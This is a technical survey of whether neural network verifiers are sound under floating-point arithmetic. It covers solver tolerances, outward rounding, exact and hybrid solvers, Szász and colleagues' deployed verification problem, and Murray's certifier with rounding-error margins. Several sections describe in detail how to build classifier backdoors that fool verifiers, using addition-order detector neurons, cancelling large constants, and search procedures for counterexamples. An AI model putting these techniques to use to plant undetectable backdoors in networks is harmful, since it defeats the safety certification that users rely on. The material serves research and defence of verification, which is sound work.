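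As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed adding a tiny random change to every weight, up to one part in 10⁹. The digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two copies of ω no longer cancel. Their difference is typically in the millions, far larger than the 1. About half the time the difference is negative, so C is always zero and the switch no longer works. Otherwise C is so large that the verifier cannot miss it. In a perturbed network whose switch still worked, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. They suggested repeating the test with new random changes, or approving the perturbed network in place of the original. They presented this only as a defence against their own attack and expected that others were possible.

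### Errors on ordinary problems

A solver can go wrong even when nobody designed the network maliciously. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave an example on which many leading solvers failed. They noted that wrong results can occur even when every coefficient and every part of the solution is a small integer.

Similar errors affected early neural network verifiers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used floating point in *Reluplex* because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Their solver might need millions of steps, each multiplying and dividing fractions whose numerators and denominators kept getting longer. To limit the accumulated error, Reluplex could recompute its current table of equations from the original one in fewer steps, but they wrote that this "does not guarantee soundness".

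Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, report that Sherlock's developers had seen several "false positive" results from Reluplex and blamed its floating-point arithmetic. The phrase could mean either false proofs or false alarms. Yang and colleagues also ran Reluplex themselves on 25 robustness properties, with and without their own tighter starting bounds. For one property, Reluplex alone reported a counterexample, but with the tighter bounds it reported that none existed. At least one of these verdicts is wrong, though the cause could as easily be a bug as rounding.

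A newer comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) compares Gurobi 12.0.3 with the interval solver IBEX on six equations in six unknown angles. IBEX, which uses outward rounding, returned 16 small boxes, each certain to contain a true solution. Gurobi returned a single point, and three of its six angles lay outside the nearest box, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

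Tsao and Talbot correctly conclude that Gurobi cannot guarantee numerically sound solutions. However, they acknowledge that the many sines and cosines in their equations probably contributed to the error, and the encoding of a ReLU network contains only linear constraints and either-or choices. The discrepancy is also millions of times smaller than Gurobi's feasibility tolerance, so it is within the error that the solver's settings allow. Their test concerns the accuracy of a solution that exists, whereas a false proof would require Gurobi to miss a solution altogether. This happened in the experiments of Zombori and colleagues, which are much more relevant to ReLU networks.

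### Outward rounding in practice

PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research organisation CEA, has an outward rounding mode. This mode replaces the result of each operation with two floating-point numbers, one at or below the exact result and one at or above it (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). It works only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

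The restriction comes from PyTorch, the software library PyRAT uses on graphics processors. PyTorch provides no way to control the rounding mode, the setting that determines whether results round down, up or to nearest. Graphics processors themselves can round in a chosen direction, and GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, uses this ability. PyRAT can change the rounding mode on a CPU, but doing so is slow. In Tsao and Talbot's small test on the SAT-ReLU benchmark, PyRAT reached one verdict in nine attempts on a CPU, while on a graphics processor it reached three, two of them wrong.

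Some descriptions of PyRAT omit the restriction to CPU. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists it as sound with respect to floating-point computation "when using CPU". Two years later, the entry in Kaulen and colleagues describes PyRAT as "maintaining floating-point soundness" without that condition, and mentions fast GPU computation for larger networks. Lemesle and colleagues claim soundness only with respect to real arithmetic, but the newer wording could also suggest that the guarantee covers the network as it runs in floating point.

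A verifier that uses linear relaxation must account for rounding errors in the coefficients as well as round the final bounds outward. For a safe lower bound on cx, it must round c down if x is positive and up if x is negative, but x may take either sign. DeepZ, a zonotope method, and DeepPoly solve this by storing an interval for each coefficient. In the small network, the terms 0.5x and −0.5x in the two upper lines cancel. If each coefficient were stored as a narrow interval, a small multiple of x would remain, and the bound on y would be slightly above 1.

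These small remainders accumulate with the width and depth of the network. Murray measured their effect on GPUPoly with five image classifiers. In binary64, GPUPoly verified the same share of test images as the method would in exact arithmetic. In binary32, the share fell from 97.09% to 90.46% for handwritten digits and from 41.26% to 0.02% for photographs of objects, and it was also practically zero on the other three networks. The intervals in these tests also allow for rounding when the network runs, so the losses are larger than numerical soundness alone would cause. They are still a strong reason to compute bounds in binary64, where the relative error of each operation is about 500 million times smaller.

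### Safe answers from an approximate solver

A verifier can use an ordinary solver safely if it doesn't take the solver's answer at face value. Neumaier and Shcherbina showed how to do this for linear programs. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on c·x, where Ax ≥ b and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. For any list λ of nonnegative multipliers,

c·x ≥ λ·b + r·x, where r = c − Aᵀλ,

because λ·(Ax − b) cannot be negative. The term r·x is at least the sum of the smaller of rᵢlᵢ and rᵢuᵢ over all i. The best multipliers solve a second linear program, the dual, and make the bound as tight as possible. But the inequality holds for every nonnegative λ, so errors in the solver's dual solution only loosen the bound. The verifier needs outward rounding only for the short final calculation.

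In the small network, the upper lines were h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h2 ≤ −0.5x + 0.5, and the best multipliers are 1 and 1. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.999. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.9995 + 0.0005x + 0.001h2.

A verifier that ignored the last two terms as rounding noise would report y ≤ 0.9995, which is false at x = 1. Neither x nor h2 can exceed 1, so the safe bound is y ≤ 1.001, which is still enough to prove y ≤ 1.5.

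The method requires a reasonable bound on every variable. Neural network verifiers usually have these bounds already, because they restrict the inputs to a region and can compute safe intervals for the neurons. PyRAT uses the same idea for zonotopes with additional constraints. Lemesle and colleagues avoided general-purpose solvers for this partly because many are unsound. PyRAT instead improves the multipliers by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, since any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound.

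If some variables have no useful bounds, a solver can adjust the approximate dual multipliers until they satisfy the dual constraints exactly. Steffy and Wolter (2013) used this method in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* and found it faster than solving every linear program exactly.

Exact rational arithmetic eliminates rounding, but its fractions can grow very long. Tobler and colleagues' certifier used it throughout, which made computing the spectral norms of large weight matrices prohibitively slow. Murray therefore later bounded these norms in binary64 and included the rounding errors in the bounds. Mixed-integer solvers can avoid most of this slowdown by combining exact and approximate steps. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Cook, Koch and colleagues, describes a solver that chooses the fastest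 safe bounding method for each problem and is "only moderately slower" than its floating-point counterpart. In *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver*, Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) improved an exact solver's performance by 23% on a standard set of problems by adding techniques that use safe rounding.

Those were general optimization problems, so performance on them may not carry over to neural networks. Jia and Rinard point out that the verifier must also derive the constraints exactly. An exact solver cannot correct a value of M that the verifier has already rounded the wrong way. Jia and Rinard considered a solver with directed rounding more practical than a fully exact one.

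### JET

Tsao and Talbot's verifier, JET, treats every input, neuron and output as a variable with an interval of possible values, and it rounds these intervals outward on both CPUs and graphics processors. Its constraints are the network's equations and the negated property. JET does not use linear programming. It also needs no either-or variables for the ReLUs, so it has no integrality tolerance or constant M.

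It narrows the intervals in both directions through the network. For a constraint a = b + c, it narrows the interval of a using those of b and c, then narrows b using a and c, and c using a and b. On the small network, the negated property is y > 1.5. Forward propagation gives h1 and h2 between 0 and 1. Backward propagation then shows that h1 = y − h2 must exceed 0.5, and so must h2. The first condition requires x > 0.5 and the second requires x < −0.5. No x satisfies both, so the property holds. Plain interval propagation could not prove this without dividing the input region.

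If no contradiction appears, JET runs the network on the midpoint of the current box of inputs. A violation there gives a counterexample. Otherwise, JET splits the box in half along its widest input interval and repeats the process on both halves. It stops dividing a box once it is no wider than 10⁻⁶ and marks it undecided. JET reports a proof only if it has ruled out every box, so this cutoff can lead to an "unknown" result but not a false proof.

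The method is slow because intervals are loose, each additional input can multiply the number of boxes, and JET must break every large sum into many three-variable constraints. In its first test, on nine SAT-ReLU instances with a limit of five minutes each, JET found two counterexamples but completed no proofs. Tsao and Talbot plan to replace the plain intervals with bounds that also capture how neurons depend on one another.

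## Does a proof about exact arithmetic cover the network as it runs?

A proof about exact arithmetic does not generally cover the network as it runs. Suppose a verifier uses a correct method, has no bugs, never rounds a bound in the wrong direction, and is given a query that matches what the engineer meant. Its verdict "proved" is then true of f, the network as a function on real numbers. But the user runs r, a program that rounds after almost every operation, and the proof contains no information about r.

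Szász and colleagues wrote down what a proof about r would have to show. They call this the deployed verification problem. As before, f includes a final layer that subtracts scores, so the robustness property is f(x) ≥ 0 near some input x*:

- Usual problem: for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, f(x) ≥ 0
- Deployed problem: for every x in X with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, and every z in r(x), z ≥ 0

X contains only the inputs that the number format can represent, so the deployed problem has fewer inputs to cover, but it is harder in other ways. The format may not represent the network's weights exactly, so the program may compute with slightly different ones. Also, r(x) contains every output the program can return with nonzero probability. Szász and colleagues ignore how likely each output is, because a guarantee has to cover the rare ones too.

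Several outputs are possible mainly because the additions can be done in different orders. An expression tree records which two numbers the computer adds first, what it adds to the result, and so on. There are three possible trees for three numbers and more than 34 million for ten, and a single neuron may add thousands of products.

Software libraries group the additions in a sum in whichever way runs fastest on the hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the squares of 10,000 entries that all equal 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 processor returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. The order of addition can also vary between runs on one processor, because parallel threads often add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial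 input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) found that this variation alone can change how the same network classifies the same input.

### Why one order of additions does not cover the others

Szász and colleagues analysed the simplest function that has this problem, a sum of fixed numbers. Their first proposition is that if interval arithmetic with outward rounding follows a particular tree, the resulting interval contains both the exact sum and the result a program gets from the same tree in the same format. At each addition, rounding down never gives more than any other rounding, and rounding up never gives less, so the interval still contains the program's value. A verifier that knows the program's one fixed tree can therefore cover r by following it. If the program may use many trees, the verifier can get a safe lower bound by following the tree with the smallest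 result.

According to the second proposition, a verifier that follows some other tree can miss an output. The proof needs only the numbers 1, 1 and ω, where ω is 2²⁴ in binary32 and 2⁵³ in binary64. Just above ω, the format contains only even integers.

- The verifier computes (1 + 1) + ω. The steps give 2 and ω + 2, and the format represents both exactly. Outward rounding has nothing to round, so the interval is the single number ω + 2.
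- The program computes (ω + 1) + 1. The number ω + 1 lies halfway between ω and ω + 2, and the tie goes to ω. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the program returns ω.

The program's result lies outside the verifier's interval. Rounding towards −∞ or towards zero gives the same result, and rounding every step up gives ω + 4, which is also outside.

An error of 2 in a total of 17 million matters if the network then subtracts ω. The verifier proves y = 2 while the program returns 0, so the property y ≥ 1 is true of f and false of r. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier made no rounding error.

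The third proposition shows that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, even though small numbers can vanish when added to a large total. A verifier therefore can't rely on sorting to find the tree with the smallest result. Szász and colleagues give the counterexample ω, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25. With rounding to nearest, if the program starts with the largest number, each addition rounds up and the total is ω + 6. Starting with the smallest gives 3.75 and then ω + 4. They suspect that finding the tree with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, but they have not proved it.

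More refined methods have the same weakness. On a sum of constants, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ adds an error term at each step, which is enough to cover 1 + 1 + ω but not a sum of nine ones followed by ω.

Practical soundness is still possible despite these propositions. Murray points out that the classical error bound, nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the absolute values, holds for any order of additions. For 1 + 1 + ω − ω in binary32, it allows an error of about 8, so the interval runs from about −6 to 10 and contains the program's 0. This bound is safe if every operation rounds in the standard way, but it is very loose. The propositions apply to verifiers that compute tighter bounds by following a single tree.

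### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues used these sums to build attacks. They put each sum into a "detector" neuron, whose output depends on how the program adds the weights. This output controls a switch in the rest of the network that, when on, shifts the answer by one class. They built the attacks into the robustly trained digit classifier in which Zombori and colleagues had hidden their own backdoor. In the table below, the trigger is the detector output that turns the switch on.

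| Network | Numbers the detector adds | Exact sum | Sum from left to right | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω, with ω = 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 in binary32, 1 in binary64 | 0 |
| Order1 | ω/4 four times, 1, −ω/4 four times; all of this 15 times over | 15 | 0 | Anything but 0 |
| Order2 | 1/256 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 1 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 512 | 512 | 0 |

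The last two detectors differ in how many orders of addition trigger them. If the program adds the numbers one at a time and −ω last, Order2 returns 0 whenever ω comes in the first half of the list. The fractions before ω then add up to less than 1 and are lost to rounding when ω is added, and each later fraction is too small to change the total. Order3 returns 0 only if ω comes first or second, because two ones added before ω make 2, which is large enough not to be rounded away.

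The precision network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic, the same as the original, but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit accuracy is above zero because the shift happens to correct a few images that the original gets wrong. Szász and colleagues also built a version with the opposite trigger, which scored 0.11% in 64-bit and 98.11% in 32-bit.

They ran the three order networks on one desktop computer in eight environments, each combining a software library (PyTorch or Flux), a processor (CPU or graphics processor) and a batch size (one or ten images). Order1 misbehaved in five environments, Order2 in one (Flux on the graphics processor with single images), and Order3 in none. Engineers normally choose the batch size for speed, but with PyTorch on the graphics processor, raising it from one image to ten changed Order1's score from 0.11% to 98.11%.

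Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed if it proved none of the images robust.

| Network | Configurations that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 10 of 10 |

The configurations that missed a backdoor typically proved 94 to 97 of the 100 images robust, as they did for the original network. A user who ran the precision network in 32-bit arithmetic could therefore have robustness certificates for almost all the images even though the network misclassifies almost all of them. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two verifiers built on them detected Order2. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, perhaps because these tools compute wider intervals or happen to add in a different order.

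Only some of the results concern practical soundness. Order1's detector returns 15 in exact arithmetic, so its f misclassifies nearly every image, and any verifier that is correct about f has to reject it. For Order2, Order3 and the precision network in the table, f behaves normally, and the false proofs were wrong only about r.

The 32-bit configuration of β-CROWN is an exception. Szász and colleagues gave it the precision network with the opposite trigger, which misbehaves when the detector returns 1. The exact sum is also 1, so f itself misbehaves. The proofs were therefore false of f too, which is a failure of numerical soundness. Szász and colleagues also report that the tool's code does nothing to account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic. β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, so their own evidence supports Murray's view that α,β-CROWN lacks numerical soundness.

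### The backdoor that nobody triggered

Order3 is the hardest case to interpret. All ten configurations missed its backdoor, but none of the eight tested environments activated it. If the guarantee covers only those environments, the experiment provides no evidence that the verdicts were false. They are false only if r(x) includes orders that nobody observed. Szász and colleagues argue that r(x) should include them, because working out which orders a complex environment can produce is very hard.

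Their argument is reasonable, since a simple loop that adds the weights from last to first, and then the constant term −ω, would trigger Order3. PyTorch and Flux don't add in that order in the tested settings, but a program written for a small embedded processor might.

Testing also gives weak evidence that an order never occurs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues studied a linear classifier with 1,000 terms on an H100 processor. They started from an exact tie between two classes and moved away from it in steps of 10⁻¹². In 1,000 real runs for each case, the classification stopped varying after 700 steps, but when they simulated different orders systematically, it kept varying until 2,400 steps. Some changes appeared only about once in a thousand identical runs.

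Rare orders of addition can also become common. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on the same processor as the classifier, tuning its size to disturb the order of the classifier's additions. This second job pushed the classifier towards the class they wanted in at least 82.7% of runs. On a shared cloud machine, another user's job could have a similar effect by accident.

The precision and Order2 results are stronger evidence than the Order3 result, because Szász and colleagues saw those networks fail in ordinary software. The Order3 failure could occur in an unknown environment, but they did not observe it.

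All of these backdoors are easy to spot because the detectors ignore the image and contain enormous weights. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that they are "quite obvious to detect". They were interested in the theory, but they note that an attacker could spread the large weights over several layers, as Zombori and colleagues did.

### Counterexamples for unaltered networks

Jia and Rinard had already shown that an attacker doesn't need to modify the network. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and verified them with MIPVerify. They then used a three-step search to look for images that MIPVerify reported as robust but that had a misclassified neighbour within ε.

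1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just proves it robust. A binary search looks for two brightness levels, at most 10⁻⁷ apart, where the proof succeeds at one and fails at the other.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the neighbour within ε on which the correct class has the smallest lead over the others.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that neighbour, and keep each change that reduces the lead in the running program. Stop after 1,000 rounds.

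The third step works because rounding errors behave almost like noise. Changing a single pixel by one millionth can make the scores jump, even when every ReLU stays on the same side of zero.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Convolution method | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
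|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method, which uses fewer multiplications but produces larger rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit. Many searches failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before it found a neighbour close enough to the boundary. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the remaining lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the program misclassified the neighbour before the third step began.

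The experiment doesn't show which rounding caused the discrepancy. MIPVerify relies on Gurobi, whose default feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is larger than many of these leads. Some of the proofs may therefore have been wrong about f too, which would be a failure of numerical soundness.

Looser verifiers were harder to exploit. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN on the MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 originals robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that only just holds. To exploit CROWN, they had to build their own network, with a neuron that only barely stays at zero throughout the region in exact arithmetic. CROWN correctly proved that the neuron stays at zero, but rounding switched it on in all five PyTorch versions and changed the class.

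### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Murray separated the two kinds of rounding by attacking the exact certifier of Tobler and colleagues, so any counterexample had to come from rounding in the running network. But this certifier uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which usually overstates how fast the scores can change. Murray wanted to know whether this overestimate was large enough to offset the rounding.

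It is possible to calculate how large the errors must be. The certifier accepts an input x if the winning score's computed lead exceeds Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Let s be the amount by which it exceeds Lε. Let x′ be a neighbour of x, and let c be the amount by which Lε overstates the real drop in the lead between x and x′. If rounding adds e to the lead at x and e′ to the lead at x′, the program's lead at x′ is

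s + c − e + e′.

The class can change only if this is negative or zero, so the difference in rounding errors, e − e′, must be at least s + c, the slack in the certificate plus the safety margin in the constant.

Murray's first search looked for any counterexample at all. It started from a test image, used a standard attack to cross the decision boundary, and then narrowed in on the boundary by repeated halving. It produced 30 pairs for each of three classifiers, and Murray stopped there. A separate check in exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. The radii depended on the number format:

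| Format | Radii ε of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| binary16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| binary32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| binary64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

So the certificates are unsound for the running network in every format. In binary32, however, the false certificates concern changes at least about 100,000 times smaller than any a user would ask about.

The second search, at the standard radii, found no counterexamples. For each certified test image, Murray ran 200 steps of an attack with five restarts and classified every candidate with the 32-bit program. The search could have missed counterexamples, but most certificates had plenty of slack and the rounding errors were tiny.

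The errors are much larger in Murray's altered networks, where the output layer cancels a large constant added in the layer before. Near one million, neighbouring binary32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so much of the detail in those neurons is lost. The output layer's sums then add rounding errors in proportion to the inflated values, and subtracting the constant leaves the errors behind. The difference between the program and f grew about a millionfold, while each classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Murray repeated the second search on the altered networks:

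| Dataset | ε | Constant | False certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1 million | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.141 | 4 million | 370 (7.9%) |

### Is rounding too small to matter?

Many practitioners would say that it does. Möller and colleagues write that people generally regard numerical deviations as harmless because they rarely change a prediction. For honestly trained networks in binary32, the evidence mostly supports this view. Murray found no false certificates at standard radii, and to produce one, Jia and Rinard had to adjust each image until its proof was about to fail.

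Further support comes from outside verification. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and compared their predictions under different running conditions. In binary32, changing only the batch size or shape did not change any labels.

The results depend heavily on the number format. Kasa and colleagues repeated the experiment in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, whose relative rounding errors are about 65,000 times larger than those of binary32. Changing the batch shape moved up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability from some classes to others. Labels did change, mostly where the two leading classes were nearly tied. Someone who verifies a network and later converts it to a shorter format to save memory can't rely on evidence from binary32.

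The type of property matters too. Robustness depends only on which score is highest, so it tolerates small errors in the scores. But a small error can violate a property such as "the score for 'do nothing' stays below 1,500" if the proved bound lies right at the limit. Kasa and colleagues found that scores often moved while labels stayed the same, so a test that counts only changed labels would miss these shifts in the scores.

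For networks from an untrusted supplier, the objection fails. Murray's altered classifiers ran in ordinary binary32 and kept nearly all their accuracy, and the refuted certificates were for ordinary test images. Without using a detector neuron, Möller and colleagues slightly altered standard image classifiers so that a chosen image received different labels on two Nvidia processors. In binary32 this worked in at least about 94% of attempts for almost every pair of processors, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. One step of further training on clean data removed most of these backdoors, but it also changes the weights, so an earlier proof would no longer apply. Möller and colleagues didn't test any verifiers, but their results show that an attacker can make a prediction depend on tiny deviations that would normally be harmless.

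A verifier that reasons only about f can't detect a network built to behave differently in floating-point arithmetic. The network that computes |x| and the version that also adds and subtracts 2²⁴ have the same f, so any statement about f applies equally to both. Likewise, the certifier of Tobler and colleagues could not distinguish Murray's altered networks from the originals.

A proof about r needs a separate bound on the rounding error, calculated from the network's weights and the number format in which it runs. Requiring a larger margin isn't enough, because a supplier can make the rounding errors larger too. A more cautious Lipschitz constant doesn't solve the problem either. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so no constant limits the change in the program's output per unit of change in the input.

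## Can a proof cover the floating-point computation itself?

A proof can cover the running program if it uses a correct description of how the program computes. The description can be loose, for example assuming only that every operation rounds in the standard way, or it can specify the exact sequence of operations. A loose description holds in more deployment environments, but it allows for errors the program never makes, so the verifier fails to prove some true properties. Specifying the exact sequence gives tighter bounds, but the description stops applying when the environment changes. Engineers can also choose a network whose arithmetic is easier to describe.

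### Adding the rounding error to the margin

Murray uses a loose description and asks for a larger margin. The starting point is the exact-arithmetic check of Tobler and colleagues. Let mⱼ(x) be the winner's lead over class j, or margin, and let Lⱼ be the Lipschitz constant for that margin. The input x is robust within a straight-line distance ε if, for every j,

mⱼ(x) > Lⱼ·ε.

Slightly increasing the constant will not make this check safe for the program. Suppose a program computes x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in binary32, from left to right. In real arithmetic the result is x, and the constant is 1. At x = 1 the first sum is a tie and rounds to 2²⁴, so the program returns 0. At the next binary32 number above 1, the sum rounds to 2²⁴ + 2 and the program returns 2. The inputs differ by 2⁻²³ and the outputs by 2, so any constant that covers this pair must be at least 2²⁴, about 17 million. Murray therefore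 keeps the constant for f and bounds the rounding error separately.

The bound uses the standard model of rounding. For an operation ∘ on two numbers, the computed result is

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u.

The term η matters only when a product is too close to zero for the normal range, and in binary32 it is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. For a sum of n products, the factor u is replaced by about nu, as in the classical error bound.

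The certifier then goes through the network layer by layer with two numbers. The radius r bounds the length of the exact vector of neuron values, and the deviation D bounds the distance between that vector and the one the program computes. Both have to hold for every input within ε of x. At the input, r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0. For a ReLU layer with weights W and constants b,

rₖ = ‖W‖·rₖ₋₁ + ‖b‖

Dₖ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·Dₖ₋₁ + κ‖|W|‖·rₖ₋₁ + u‖b‖,

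plus a negligible term for numbers close to zero. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the most by which W can stretch a vector, and |W| is W without its minus signs. The factor κ is about (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs. The first part of Dₖ is the error from earlier layers, stretched by this one, and the rest is new. ReLU itself adds no error, because it returns either its input or zero.

This model fails if a number becomes too large for the format. Before computing Dₖ, the certifier checks that no product or sum in layer k can overflow, even allowing for the deviation Dₖ₋₁. The check uses only the previous layer's deviation, so the argument is not circular.

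On the small network that computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1, these formulas bound the total error by about 10u, or 6 × 10⁻⁷ in binary32, so the program's output is at most about 1.0000006. This proves y ≤ 1.5 for the program but not y ≤ 1, although the program makes no error. For the deceptive version, which adds and subtracts 2²⁴, the same formulas give an error bound of about 9.7. The true error never exceeds 1, but the bound is large enough to prevent the false proof of y ≥ 0.5.

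The final check has to allow for rounding twice, at x and at a neighbour x′, because the Lipschitz constant links only the exact margins at the two points. Let E be the margin error at x, and E′ the largest margin error anywhere within ε. If m̂ⱼ(x) is the margin that the program computes, the new check is

m̂ⱼ(x) − Lⱼ·ε − E − E′ > 0.

If every class j passes, the program gives the same class to every input within ε that the format can represent, and it never overflows during the computation.

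The bounds E and E′ assume the worst case at every layer, so they are often far too large. Someone who certifies a network before deployment can tighten them by also running it on x in binary64. They can then replace the worst-case deviation at x with the distance between the two runs' hidden values plus the tiny error bound for the binary64 run. The binary64 run also gives the lengths of the hidden vectors, which are usually much smaller than r. Using these lengths, with an allowance for moving a distance ε from x, gives a smaller E′.

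All of this depends on never underestimating a spectral norm. An easy upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On Murray's networks it is 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer, which inflates the product over all layers by a factor of at least 10,000. Gram iteration gives a tighter bound. It replaces W with WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of W's, and repeats this several times. It then takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with square roots. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the Frobenius norm is 1.41. One step of Gram iteration lowers the bound to 1.19, and twelve steps to 1.00008.

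This method took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network with the exact fractions that Tobler and colleagues used. Murray's binary64 version takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network, and the norms it computes agree with the exact method's to about ten digits.

### What the extra margin costs

Murray tested the certifier on six networks running in binary32. Three are the image classifiers from the counterexample search. The others classify particle-physics measurements (HIGGS) and handwritten characters (EMNIST, with 62 or 47 classes). The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the certifier proved robust.

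| Dataset | Exact-arithmetic check | Worst-case rounding bounds | With binary64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy under the worst-case bounds. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point, so network size does not explain the loss. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input, whereas L·ε grows with ε. The norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius ε used for that dataset, compared with about 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the extra margin for CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than L·ε.

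The number format matters even more, since the certifier loses no certificates in binary64 but issues none in binary16. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and 3,072 times the binary16 rounding error of 2⁻¹¹ is 1.5, so the allowance for rounding exceeds the values. Many deployed networks use 16-bit formats, and this method currently can't certify them. Accelerators often multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, and Murray suggests that modelling this mixed arithmetic could restore useful certificates.

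The certifier rejected every false certificate from the counterexample searches. It certified no images at the standard radii for the altered networks with large cancelling constants. Those networks classify most images correctly, so a user would immediately notice the difference between their accuracy and the certifier's results.

GPUPoly is the closest competitor. In binary32, its own interval arithmetic makes most of its proofs fail, so Murray built a more lenient version that computes its bounds in binary64 and allows for binary32 rounding only in the network's multiplications. This version ignores some of the rounding in the network's additions, so it is not sound for binary32, but the omission can only help its score.

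| Dataset | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified for binary32 | Murray's certifier, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 70.06 |

GPUPoly attaches an error to every product in its analysis, and these errors multiply through the layers. Murray's method has one error term per margin, which grows only with the spectral norms. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the modified GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

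However, the choice of networks favours the Lipschitz method, because all of them were trained with a procedure that keeps Lipschitz constants small. An ordinarily trained network would probably have much larger constants, and the exact-arithmetic check would then fail on most inputs even before accounting for rounding. The results show that rounding makes little difference for networks trained for this kind of certificate, but they are weak evidence about other networks.

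### Where the machine-checked proof stops

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The checked results include the overflow conditions, the deviation bound, the final check and the binary64 Gram iteration. The proofs assume Rocq's standard axioms and textbook facts about spectral norms.

The method has a machine-checked proof, but no proof covers the separate Python program, about 2,000 lines long, that issued the certificates. The soundness of that implementation rests on testing and review. Murray checked that the program's exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on the three image networks, and audited the new parts by reading them.

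Generative AI helped write both the proofs and the Python. This hardly matters for the proofs, provided that the definitions and theorems express what Murray intended, because Rocq rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. A mistake in the Python could remain unless someone noticed it.

The theorem also covers fewer environments than a user might expect. On paper, the error bound holds for any order of additions, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed sequential order. The theorem does not cover software that replaces numbers very close to zero with zero. TensorFlow does this in binary32 and offers no supported way to switch it off, so Murray ran the experiments in NumPy. An extension of the theorem handles such software by adding an error of about 10⁻³⁸ per operation, but this extension has not been checked in Rocq.

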